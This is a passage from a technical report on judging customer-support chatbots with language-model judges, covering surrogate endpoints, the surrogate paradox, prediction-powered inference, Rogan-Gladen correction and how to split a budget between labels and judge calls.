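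The test is a poor measure of the checker's false alarms, because Ghafouri used only clean runs that had passed the checker. Mohammadi's experience suggests false alarms could be a problem. He wrote an extra rule about the order of steps, which caught all 50 faults of one type and raised no false alarms on scripted runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that his other rules had passed.

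Rules also can't detect when an ordinary conversation stopped before the user had what they wanted. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) propose a check that needs neither a judge nor labels. They train a model on a service's conversations to predict either an end marker or further turns. If the model predicts further turns after the real conversation has stopped, the user's goal was probably unmet. The method assumes that failures are rare, so it is a poor fit for a help desk that fails to solve 38% of its customers' problems.

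The help desk can use code to check anything its own systems record, such as whether a promised credit reached the account or an engineer's visit is in the calendar. To check that the visit avoids a day when the customer is away, it would also need the assistant or the judge to find that day in the conversation and store it.

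## Whether judge scores can stand in for user outcomes

The help desk wants to use the judge's score as a surrogate for whether the customer's connection worked the next day. Even a judge that found every error in a transcript could not determine that outcome. Medical researchers have long used surrogates in clinical trials, and have learned that a measurement can predict an outcome well but still lead them to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

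### Surrogate endpoints and the surrogate index

In a cancer trial, it may take years to learn whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers may measure whether it shrinks tumours instead. Survival is the true endpoint and tumour size is the surrogate endpoint. Even if patients with smaller tumours usually live longer, a drug that shrinks tumours could shorten lives through its side effects.

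In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains that the standard requires a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria for meeting the standard. The treatment must affect the true endpoint, it must affect the surrogate, the true endpoint must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint.

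The last criterion, often called Prentice's condition, is the hardest to meet. For the help desk, the treatment is the change of policy. If S is the judge's score and Y is 1 when the problem is solved, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S, π₀) = P(Y = 1 | S, π₁).

For judge scores to stand in for user outcomes, two sessions with the same score must be equally likely to end in a solution, whichever assistant the customer talked to. A surrogate marker that meets the criteria for one treatment can fail them for another, so a judge whose scores were a good surrogate when the help desk last updated its assistant may be a bad one for π₁.

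A single measurement rarely captures a treatment's whole effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measurements into a prediction of the long-term outcome. They had in mind programmes such as job training, whose effect on lifetime earnings takes decades to observe. Their index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where s can be a list of scores and x contains facts settled beforehand, such as the type of fault. The help desk would estimate μ from π₀'s log, which has both scores and outcomes. It would then apply μ to every session with π₁ and take the average:

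predicted V(π₁) = average of μ(S, X) over π₁'s sessions.

### What the assumptions mean for a chatbot

This prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out as unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability.

Unconfoundedness means that nothing except the policy differs systematically between the groups being compared. The help desk can arrange this by giving both versions the same scenarios. Comparing π₀'s customers in February with π₁'s in March would not ensure this, because a storm in March could change the mix of faults.

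Surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition with X taken into account, requires the judge's scores to capture every way in which the new version affects whether customers get their problems solved. A transcript doesn't show that replies take 20 seconds to arrive or that the service is down. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe five support agents at the bank Nubank. Customer satisfaction rose with all five, but for one the share of customers served without a human fell slightly. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures in requests to the language model, which would probably never show up in the test conversations a judge grades.

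Comparability means that scores relate to outcomes in the same way in the log and in the new data. This may not hold for simulated sessions. When a real customer writes "that worked, thanks", their connection is usually working. A simulated customer has no router, so the same words and the same score are weaker evidence. The judge must also stay the same, since a new judge model may score identical sessions differently.

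The help desk can't test surrogacy and comparability separately because all its outcomes come from π₀. If sessions scoring 8 out of 10 were solved less often with π₁ than with π₀, the company's prediction would be wrong whether the cause was the assistant, the customers or the simulation.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes can also make surrogacy fail. Easy faults lead to both pleasant conversations and solutions, so the high scores in π₀'s log may come mostly from conversations about easy faults. If π₁ gets high scores on hard faults because it is more polite, μ will predict too many solutions. Including the type of fault in X reduces this error, but the log may not record how hard each fault was.

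### A higher score and a worse result

The invented figures below, for a different support assistant, show how badly a surrogate can mislead. In the log, the old policy solved the problem in 80% of the sessions that the judge rated high and in 50% of the others. It earned a high rating in half its sessions, so it solved

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of problems.

The new policy earns high ratings in 80% of its sessions.

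| New policy's sessions | Share of sessions | Solved, as predicted from the log | Solved in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Rated low | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 74% | 58% |

The company would release the new policy expecting a 9-point gain and see a 7-point loss. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse.

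Checking the judge against the old log would not reveal the problem, because the difference between 80% and 50% is real. Even among the new policy's sessions, highly rated ones go better than the rest.

Some of the fall from 80% to 60% could occur without any harm to customers. Suppose the new policy solves exactly the same problems as the old one, but its warmer closing messages raise 30 sessions in every 100 from a low rating to a high one. Half of those 30 sessions still end with the problem solved. The solved rate among highly rated sessions therefore falls to (50 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.5)/80, or about 69%, while the overall rate stays at 65%. For the rate among highly rated sessions to fall to 60%, the new policy must solve fewer problems. It might, for instance, convince customers that a fault has gone, so that they leave before anyone finds the cause.

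### An Amazon chatbot with few ratings

Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, in *From Metrics to Meaning*, applied the surrogate index to a question-answering chatbot at Amazon. Users could rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down, but they rated only about 3% of them. A language-model judge could score every answer, so the researchers used six of its scores as surrogates. These covered whether the answer and its sources were relevant and complete, whether the answer kept to the sources, and whether it repeated itself.

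The researchers wanted to know how an update had affected user satisfaction between February and March. They estimated the change directly from the ratings, then again from the judge's scores.

| Questions | Direct estimate | Surrogate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The theme that the update targeted | −0.362 (200 ratings) | −0.029 (1,264 questions) |
| All questions | +0.164 (134 ratings) | −0.059 (3,302 questions) |

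Both methods showed a fall in satisfaction on the targeted theme, but one estimate was 12 times as large as the other. Across all questions, one method showed a rise and the other a fall. All four estimates were statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues trust the judge's scores as a surrogate because the judge scored questions whether or not anyone had rated the answer. People with strong feelings are more likely to leave a rating, so the few who do may not represent everyone else. Zhao and colleagues also think correcting for this self-selection explains why the surrogate estimates are smaller.

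The other possibility is that the surrogate failed. Users may have liked something about the updated chatbot that the six scores don't measure, such as its speed or tone. Zhao and colleagues state that surrogacy holds because the version affects ratings only through observable qualities of the answers, but the six scores may not capture all of those qualities.

Self-selection is also a problem for the surrogate, because the researchers had to estimate the link between scores and satisfaction from the same volunteers' ratings. The index can correct for raters having received better or worse answers than other users, but not for raters being harder to please when answers are equally good. Random noise in the judge's scores would also shrink the estimates, so their small size is not evidence that the method removed a bias.

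The direct estimate is no more reliable. The share of positive ratings fell slightly, from 17% in February (10 of 58) to 15% in March (31 of 212). The reported rise of 0.164 comes from a subsample balanced by theme, after adjustment for user characteristics. The update was also not randomly assigned, and the number of questions grew from 1,413 to 6,616 between the two months, so the users and their questions may have changed.

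The study therefore can't show which estimate is right, and the method gets only weak support from estimates that agreed in sign in one case out of two. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would have helped if most had replied. Zhao and colleagues then used the index as the help desk intends to. They generated answers to 1,412 old questions with a version that no user had seen and predicted a gain of 0.029, but they had no ratings of those answers to check the prediction against.

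### Judges compared with participants and live experiments

Most of the agreement figures earlier in the report compare judges with annotators who took no part in the conversations they read. Züfle and colleagues also compared judges with participants, using recorded conversations between strangers who had rated how well things went. The best judge's scores correlated with those ratings at only 0.32, and the best result from a transcript alone was 0.28. These were casual conversations between people, and a participant's enjoyment may not show much in the words.

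The researchers then tested the judges on 200 phone conversations about booking or changing a flight, between callers and either one of four AI systems or a human agent. Human raters compared pairs of conversations on how well the agent had completed the task. Individual raters agreed with the others 84.2% of the time. No judge did better than always choosing the shorter conversation, which was right 65.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, which had been the best pairwise judge of the casual conversations, was right 52.2% of the time. The raters were not the callers, though, and stronger judges might do better.

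The longer of two casual conversations was usually more successful, but among the flight calls the shorter one usually was. A rule for predicting success learned from the casual conversations could therefore rank the less successful calls higher. Züfle and colleagues found that they could put different judges on a common scale by shifting and stretching their scores, and that this carried over to the flight calls. But such an adjustment doesn't change the order of any judge's scores, so it can't help a judge pick the better conversation.

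Predicting the winner of a live experiment is a harder test for a judge. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of two versions of a web page and had it predict which had done better with real visitors. Across 330 experiments, its agreement with the results was barely above chance (κ = 0.14). On the 150 experiments with a statistically significant winner, κ was 0.11, and the 95% interval included zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, did no better. Raw accuracy would have hidden this failure, because always picking the new page would have been right about 76% of the time.

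Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with one another far more (κ = 0.74 to 0.88) than with the experiments' results (κ of about 0.2). Fifteen practitioners with experience of such experiments also agreed fairly well with one another (κ = 0.53) but picked winners no better than chance. Dooskin attributes this to people and models having absorbed the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page. If so, agreement between a help desk's judge and its support experts may show only that both share an idea of what good support looks like.

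Dooskin's company sells a product that makes these predictions, so the poor results are more credible. It promotes a version that abstains when the judge's repeated votes are divided. That version did better on the original experiments (κ = 0.31 on those with significant results). A stricter version, which required unanimous votes, had a κ of −0.10 on 33 new predictions, but that is too few to show whether abstaining helps.

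Screenshots are a harder test than transcripts because they don't show anything a user did. But evidence from conversational assistants is also mixed. At Meta, Li and colleagues compared their calibrated predictor with five other offline evaluators, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checkers, on 157 pairs of versions with live results. Their predictor identified significant gains and losses with an F1 score of 72%, while the best of the other five scored 47%. The results for two of those five are approximate because the researchers had to read them off screenshots.

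Gupta and colleagues report the opposite at Nubank, where judges' scores on simulated conversations correlated strongly with live results for an agent that handles card deliveries. In live tests of that agent, customer satisfaction rose by 37 points and the share of customers served without a human rose by 29 points. Gains that large are easier to predict than the differences of a few points that usually separate two versions of a mature product.

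### Learning from many past changes

Prentice's condition concerns individual sessions. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a release decision depends instead on whether changes that raise the judge's score more also tend to raise the real outcome more. This property, called trial-level surrogacy, can be checked by comparing the effects on the score and the outcome across many past changes.

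Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy can each hold without the other. Suppose each past update raised the pass rate and the solved rate equally, but in different sessions. The change in pass rate would then perfectly predict the change in solved rate, but the judge's scores would still fail Prentice's condition. Conversely, the score might explain the whole effect of each update, but if the relationship between score and outcome differed each time, the relationship learned from the last update could not be used to predict the effect of the next.

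Trial-level surrogacy suits the release decision better, but it requires a long record of experiments. Schultzberg gives the example of an invented support agent. The company has data on 200 past changes, and the judge's scores explain 60% of the variation in the changes' true effects. If the company accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help, it could skip the live test and release any change that raises the judge's score by at least 2.94 points, or reject any that lowers it by at least 3.02. About 80% of changes would fall between those limits and still need a live experiment.

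A small inconsistency in the judge can also reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies from the old version and fails 95% of bad ones. The new version gives good replies 65% of the time, a true gain of 2 points, but the judge passes only 87% of its good replies. The gain that the judge reports, in points, is

(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25.

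As with length bias, judging more replies would not correct this.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. A judge rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get. Differences in these ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks, even after a correction for measurement noise, and the method sent every change to a live test. Live testing was the right choice because the judge rated clarity, and a vague headline may attract more clicks.

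### When the change is new

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used the same archive but asked a language model to predict the click rate itself. They looked at 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Question headlines lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model's raw predictions had the right direction but only 39% of the real effect's size. After the researchers used real click data to learn a flexible conversion from predictions to outcomes, the estimates rose to 62% to 68% of the real effect, and the remaining gap was within sampling error.

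This result is more encouraging than the 2%, and asking the model about the right outcome may have helped. But Persson and colleagues also had an easier task. They estimated one average effect over hundreds of experiments, whereas Schultzberg needed the ratings to explain why some experiments had larger effects than others. The conversion also came from other experiments on the same website, so it drew on many similar cases.

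Part of the shortfall in the raw estimate may be noise, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. With a linear conversion, Persson and colleagues show that noise shrinks the estimated effect to a fraction

R = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / K)

of its true size, where K is the number of answers averaged for each case. If signal and noise have equal variance, one answer recovers half the effect and ten answers recover 91%. The help desk could therefore have the judge grade each session several times and use the average. This removes random variation but not bias.

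Persson and colleagues also propose a way to test surrogacy on past changes. The help desk would need sessions from at least two earlier versions, with scores and outcomes for both. It would use some of the sessions to fit a single conversion from scores to outcomes, then compare predicted and actual solved rates for each version on the rest. If the predicted rate for one version is 60% but the actual rate is 52%, and chance can't explain the gap, then either surrogacy fails or the conversion is badly fitted.

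Passing the test doesn't prove that surrogacy holds for the next version. A new version may affect customers in a way no earlier version did, and only outcomes from that version can reveal it. Persson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify surrogacy for a truly novel change without human outcomes. Using language models would therefore save the most on novel changes, where there is the least reason to trust their scores. Experiments on people avoid this problem because random assignment justifies the comparison.

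Their simulation demonstrates the point poorly. A conversion learned from two old treatments was off by 0.14 for a new treatment whose true effect was 0.72, but it was also off by 0.12 for the old treatments, whose true effect was 0.30. The argument doesn't depend on the simulation, though, and seems hard to refute.

This matters more when the change is new. If the company has already released several versions that asked more questions than their predecessors, and the judge's scores predicted the effect of each, the company has some reason to trust the judge on π₁. If π₁ is the first version to ask diagnostic questions, the company can't tell from the log whether a well-rated diagnostic session ends with a working connection, so it needs some real outcomes from π₁, even if only from a small pilot.

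### Which outcome to predict

Before judge scores can stand in for user outcomes, the company needs to know which outcome it wants to predict. Ratings, return visits and solved problems are plausible targets, but an update to the chatbot can improve one and worsen another.

Satisfaction ratings come directly from customers, but few people give them, and an assistant can raise them without helping more people. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually improve satisfaction by transferring difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff. The assistant's ratings then rise because it keeps the easy cases, but it serves a smaller share of customers by itself. A company that looked only at that share could make the opposite mistake and leave customers struggling to reach human staff.

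Return visits are easy to record for every user, but their meaning depends on the product. Li and colleagues' classifier predicts whether a user will return within six hours. They warn that this target can't separate users who return because the assistant was useful from those who return because it wasn't, and that engagement is not the same as user welfare. At a help desk, for example, a customer who returns that soon probably still has the original problem.

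Short-term and long-term results can also conflict. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign over time, but they named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often. Three weeks after YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5%, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A new chatbot version often changes content quality, so the general rule that effects keep their sign may be less reassuring for chatbots than for other products.

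*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares predictions from early data with two months of observation for more ordinary changes at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but most of the experiments had no significant effect, which makes agreement easy. If Netflix had released every change with a significant predicted gain, 79% of those releases would have been correct decisions, and it would have missed 35% of the changes that deserved release.

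Those predictions started from the behaviour of real users. If the help desk chose customer retention as its target, the judge's score would have to stand in for a solved problem, and a solved problem for retention. Persson and colleagues note that the assumptions compound in such a chain, which is a good reason to choose an outcome close to the conversation.

For the help desk, the best target is probably the one in Schultzberg's support example: a problem resolved with no transfer to a human and no further contact within seven days. It is harder to inflate than a rating, and the company can compute it for every real session. But it counts customers who give up or switch to another provider as successes. The company could phone a random sample of customers who didn't make contact again to estimate how often this happens.

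The company should also watch a few outcomes it isn't trying to improve, such as cancellations and complaints. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams there roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures such as crash rates and retention. It also reports that no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. The company should choose the target outcome and these other measures before it sees π₁'s scores. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever outcome the judge predicts will improve.

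## Correcting the judge with a small labelled sample

Suppose the company can find out what really happened in only 100 of the help desk's sessions with π₁, while the judge can grade 1,000 or more. If the company chooses the 100 at random, it can estimate how far the judge's scores are from the trusted labels on average. It can then use that estimate to correct the judge's scores on the other sessions, even if it doesn't know why the judge is wrong.

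### From scores to outcomes

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw sessions with π₁ at random. The sample must not favour sessions that the judge flagged or that look interesting.
2. Obtain a trusted label for each one. In a pilot with real customers, the label can be the solved mark. A simulated session has no such mark, so an expert who can't see the judge's score has to decide whether the problem was solved.
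3. Use the labelled sessions to fit a conversion from the judge's score to the expected outcome.
4. Apply the conversion to every session with π₁ and average the results.
5. Calculate an interval that allows for having learned the conversion from only a few labels.

If experts label simulated sessions, the result estimates how often experts would call a simulated problem solved. No later step can turn this estimate into a rate for real customers.

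For a yes/no judge, the conversion is two solved rates, one for the labelled sessions the judge passed and one for those it failed. For a judge that gives scores, a common choice is isotonic regression, which finds the conversion that fits the labels most closely and never decreases as the score rises. In the invented example below, people have labelled 20 sessions at each score.

| Judge's score | Solved, according to the labels | Solved, after isotonic regression |
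|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 60% | 55% |
| 8 | 50% | 55% |
| 9 | 80% | 80% |

Sessions scoring 8 had a lower solved rate than those scoring 7, probably by chance, since the sample is so small. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and assigns their combined average to both scores, which leaves the overall average unchanged. If 10% of π₁'s sessions score 6, 20% score 7, 20% score 8 and 50% score 9, the predicted solved rate is 66%.

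The method doesn't assume that a step from 6 to 7 is worth as much as a step from 8 to 9. But it can't extrapolate beyond the labelled scores. If π₁ has sessions that score 3, the method assigns them the same 40% rate as a score of 6, although their true rate may be much lower. Landesberg and Narayan therefore raise a warning when more than 5% of a new policy's scores fall outside the labelled range.

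The conversion also can't separate sessions that the judge scores identically. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that the judge gave the same score, 0.85, to 61% of 480 labelled replies from Landesberg and Narayan's public sample. Sood concludes that such a judge is better at comparing two replies than at measuring one. In the 26 cases where the judge scored two replies to the same prompt differently, it picked the better one 22 times. However, 18 of the 26 cases involved a deliberately unhelpful assistant, and the judge got all 18 right. It was right in four of the other eight, so the sample doesn't show that the judge can compare assistants of similar quality.

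### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average directly:

corrected value = judge's average on the unlabelled sessions − (judge's average − people's average, both on the labelled sessions)

Suppose the judge's scores average 0.80 on 1,000 sessions with π₁. On another 100 sessions from the same pool, the judge's scores average 0.82 and people's labels average 0.70. The judge overrates the labelled sessions by 0.12 on average, so the corrected value is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

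The uncertainty has two sources. One is the judge's average, which would differ slightly with another 1,000 sessions. The other is the estimated error, which would differ with another 100 labels. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that the residuals, which are the label minus the score for each labelled session, have a standard deviation of 0.4. Then the standard error is

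√(0.3²/1,000 + 0.4²/100) = √(0.00009 + 0.0016) ≈ 0.041,

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.76. An interval calculated from the judge's scores alone would run from 0.78 to 0.82. It would look far more precise, but it wouldn't contain the corrected value.

The old version's solved rate of 0.62 lies inside the corrected interval, so the company can't yet conclude that π₁ is better. Grading more sessions would hardly help, because nearly all the variance comes from the labels. If the estimate stayed at 0.68, the company would need about 190 labels for the interval to exclude 0.62.

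The judge also adds little precision here. If the labels are yes or no, the 100 labels alone give an estimate of 0.70, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.79. Adding 1,000 judged sessions makes that interval only about a tenth narrower, because scores and labels are only moderately correlated. With these figures, the correlation is about 0.5 and its square is 0.26. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

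A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

corrected value = people's average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled sessions − judge's average on labelled sessions)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, while λ = 0 gives an estimate from the labels alone, without the judge. The method chooses the λ that should give the smallest variance, so a bad judge does little harm. In the illustration, the best λ is about 0.7, and the estimate becomes 0.69 with almost the same interval.

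The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations, Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, testing raw judge scores was most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect". The likely reason, as with length bias, is that even a small bias can decide the result when there is less noise.

### Estimating how common a defect is

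Sometimes the company wants to know how common a defect is, such as wrong advice about routers, and the judge flags sessions that seem to have it. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect screening tests, needs two facts about the judge. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of defective sessions that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound sessions that it leaves alone. The flagged sessions are a mixture of real defects and false alarms:

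flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 4% of sessions, with a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 99%. The true rate is then (0.04 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.22 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.03/0.21, or about 14%, more than three times the flagged rate.

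Small changes in the inputs can change this estimate a great deal. With a specificity of 98%, it falls to 10%, and with 96% it falls to zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. The sensitivity of 22% is also uncertain. It comes from the small test of the coffee company's automatic checks described earlier, and its 95% interval is 6% to 55%. As sensitivity rises across that interval, the estimated defect rate falls from about 57% to 6%.

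Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to their ordering assistant only as a rough illustration. They had not measured specificity, and their 22% is the share of fault types the judge caught (two of nine), whereas the formula needs the share of defective sessions the judge flags. A judge that catches only two types could still flag most defective sessions if those two were the common ones.

The formula gives 0/0 for a judge that never flags anything, because its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. The flagged rate would be zero whether 1% or 40% of sessions were defective, so no multiplier can turn it into an estimate of the defect rate. The coffee company's release gate had this problem.

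If the judge is known to catch some cases of a defect, a flagged rate of zero puts an upper limit on the likely true rate. For example, if a judge with 22% sensitivity flagged none of 1,000 sessions, the true rate would probably be below about 1.4%. But the company can only measure sensitivity on labelled sessions that contain the defect. Without those, it has to estimate the rate from the labels alone. Prediction-powered inference does the same when every judge score is zero.

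### Comparing the two corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for yes/no judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They proved that with large samples, even basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ does better still, and no standard method can beat it for yes/no verdicts in large samples.

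The main reason is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound and defective sessions equally often. The formula divides every sampling error by J, so a J of 0.2 makes the errors five times as large. In simulations with a J of 0.2, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

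The researchers then used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labels and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked how often each 90% interval contained the win rate from all the votes.

| Method | Typical width of the interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
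|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | Not a valid interval | From 0% to nearly always, depending on the judge and models |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly over 90% |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 | About 90% |

A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.76 wide is useless. The PPI++ intervals are also too wide for most decisions. The true win rates were between 0.45 and 0.52, so an interval 0.27 wide can't show which model people preferred. The correction removed the judges' bias, which matters, but judges this weak seem to have added no precision, since by the standard formula the 41 to 49 labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

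According to the conference site's summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, calibration is often, though not always, more reliable for the same number of labels. An experiment by Landesberg and Narayan shows one exception. When the labelled sample had the same mix of outcomes as the test data, their calibration method had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen. They then chose labelled samples in which one answer won only 30% of the time, but about 51% of the time in the test data. Their method's estimate was now 0.14 too low, while Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007. This is because calibration's conversion from scores to outcomes depends on how common good outcomes are, while Rogan-Gladen uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which don't necessarily change with that rate.

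### Reusing the old version's labels

This exception matters to the help desk because it already has 10,000 outcomes for π₀. Fitting the conversion on π₀'s log and applying it to π₁ would require no new labels.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of solved sessions and 40% of unsolved ones, whichever version the customer talked to. π₀ solves 62% of problems, so the judge passes 71% of its sessions. Of the sessions it passes, 79% were solved, and of those it fails, 21% were. Now suppose π₁ really solves 72%. The judge passes 76% of its sessions, and the conversion learned from π₀ predicts

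0.76 × 0.79 + 0.24 × 0.21 ≈ 65%.

A real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of only 3. The Rogan-Gladen formula, applied to passes instead of defects, recovers the true pass rate: (0.76 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.72.

But Rogan-Gladen is right here only because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where the mistakes differed. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The correction made the error much larger because J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate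 labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one is only weak evidence that the correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction produced a significant 8.9-point gap between models that were really 0.3 points apart.

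### Checking the conversion on each new version

Causal Judge Evaluation (Landesberg and Narayan) lets a team reuse the old version's labels but requires a check. The team fits the conversion on the old version, then obtains about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new one. For every newly labelled session, it subtracts the predicted outcome from the actual one. If the average of these errors is consistent with zero, the team keeps the conversion. If not, it refits the conversion with labels from the new version or declines to say how good that version is.

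This requirement is weaker than the surrogacy assumption because it allows the conversion to be wrong for individual sessions, provided the errors cancel on average. For example, the judge might overrate billing sessions and underrate sessions about broken routers by amounts that cancel. The average for π₁ would then be right, but the company couldn't use the scores to compare the two kinds of session, and the average could become wrong if router faults became more common.

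Landesberg and Narayan tested the protocol on the 4,961 single-turn Chatbot Arena prompts mentioned earlier. The old policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt. The conversion passed the check for a second run of the same model, the model with a different prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version told to confuse and mislead users, overestimating that version's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That version still ranked last despite this overestimate.

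An overestimate of 0.31 is easy to detect, but a realistic candidate would probably have a smaller one. With 100 labels and the residual standard deviation of 0.4 from the earlier illustration, the help desk would detect an average error of 0.11 about 80% of the time. It would usually miss an error of 0.05, which could be the whole difference between π₀ and π₁. The help desk should therefore report the average error with its interval and not treat a pass as proof that the error is zero.

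The company could also subtract the estimated error from π₁'s predicted outcome, whether or not the check passes. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the conversion, because subtracting corrects only the average. But if the company needs only the average and drew the labels at random, subtracting is prediction-powered inference with converted scores and seems adequate.

The benchmark also shows how much the intervals depend on step 5. Intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. After calibration, intervals that treated the conversion as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage rose to about 95% when the researchers also corrected for the average leftover error and used a bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the existing data with replacement, refits the conversion and recalculates the estimate. Repeating this 2,000 times produces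 a spread of estimates that shows how much the result depends on which examples happened to be labelled.

The 95% figure excludes the unhelpful version, for which the conversion failed. The trusted labels also came from GPT-5 rather than people. GPT-5 and the judge, the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, used the same prompt, and any preference the two models share would not show up in the residuals. The data were single replies, so they don't show how well a conversion transfers when a new assistant changes the course of a conversation.

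A smaller experiment on programming problems had better labels, since automatic tests determined whether the code worked. For two versions that passed the check, calibration with 97 labels reduced the typical error from 0.048 to 0.033. The check also showed that GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points. This may be self-preference, or the judge may have missed the kinds of mistakes it also makes.

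### Dividing a budget between labels and judge calls

Every judged session reduces the variance a little, and every label reduces it more but costs more. If the variance is A/n + B/m for n judged sessions and m labels, Landesberg and Narayan show that the best ratio is

m/n = √(cost of a judged session / cost of a label) × √(B/A).

In the earlier illustration, A is 0.3² = 0.09 and B is 0.4² = 0.16. Suppose it costs $0.10 to simulate and judge a session and $5 for an expert to label one. The best ratio of labelled to judged sessions is then √0.02 × √1.78, or about 0.19. With $1,000, the help desk should judge about 960 sessions and label 180, for a margin of error of about 0.06. If it instead spent the same money judging 5,000 sessions and labelling 100, the margin would be 0.08.

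The company can check its budget split without the formula. At the best split, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending, about 90% here. If labels account for 90% of the variance but get half the budget, the company should buy more labels.

The cheapest design that ranks policies well may have too few labels to measure each policy precisely. With labels for 5% of prompts, Landesberg and Narayan ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. That result depended on having about 5,000 prompts and clearly different policies. Across all sample sizes and label shares, the figure was 94%. In a run of 1,000 prompts with 50 labels, about 90% of the variance came from the conversion, and by their own formula 17% of prompts should have been labelled.

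These costs assume that the company pays for every label. The help desk gets outcomes for π₀ for free, so it should spend its labelling budget on π₁. A pilot also exposes real customers to an assistant that may be worse, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Why the sample should consist of sessions

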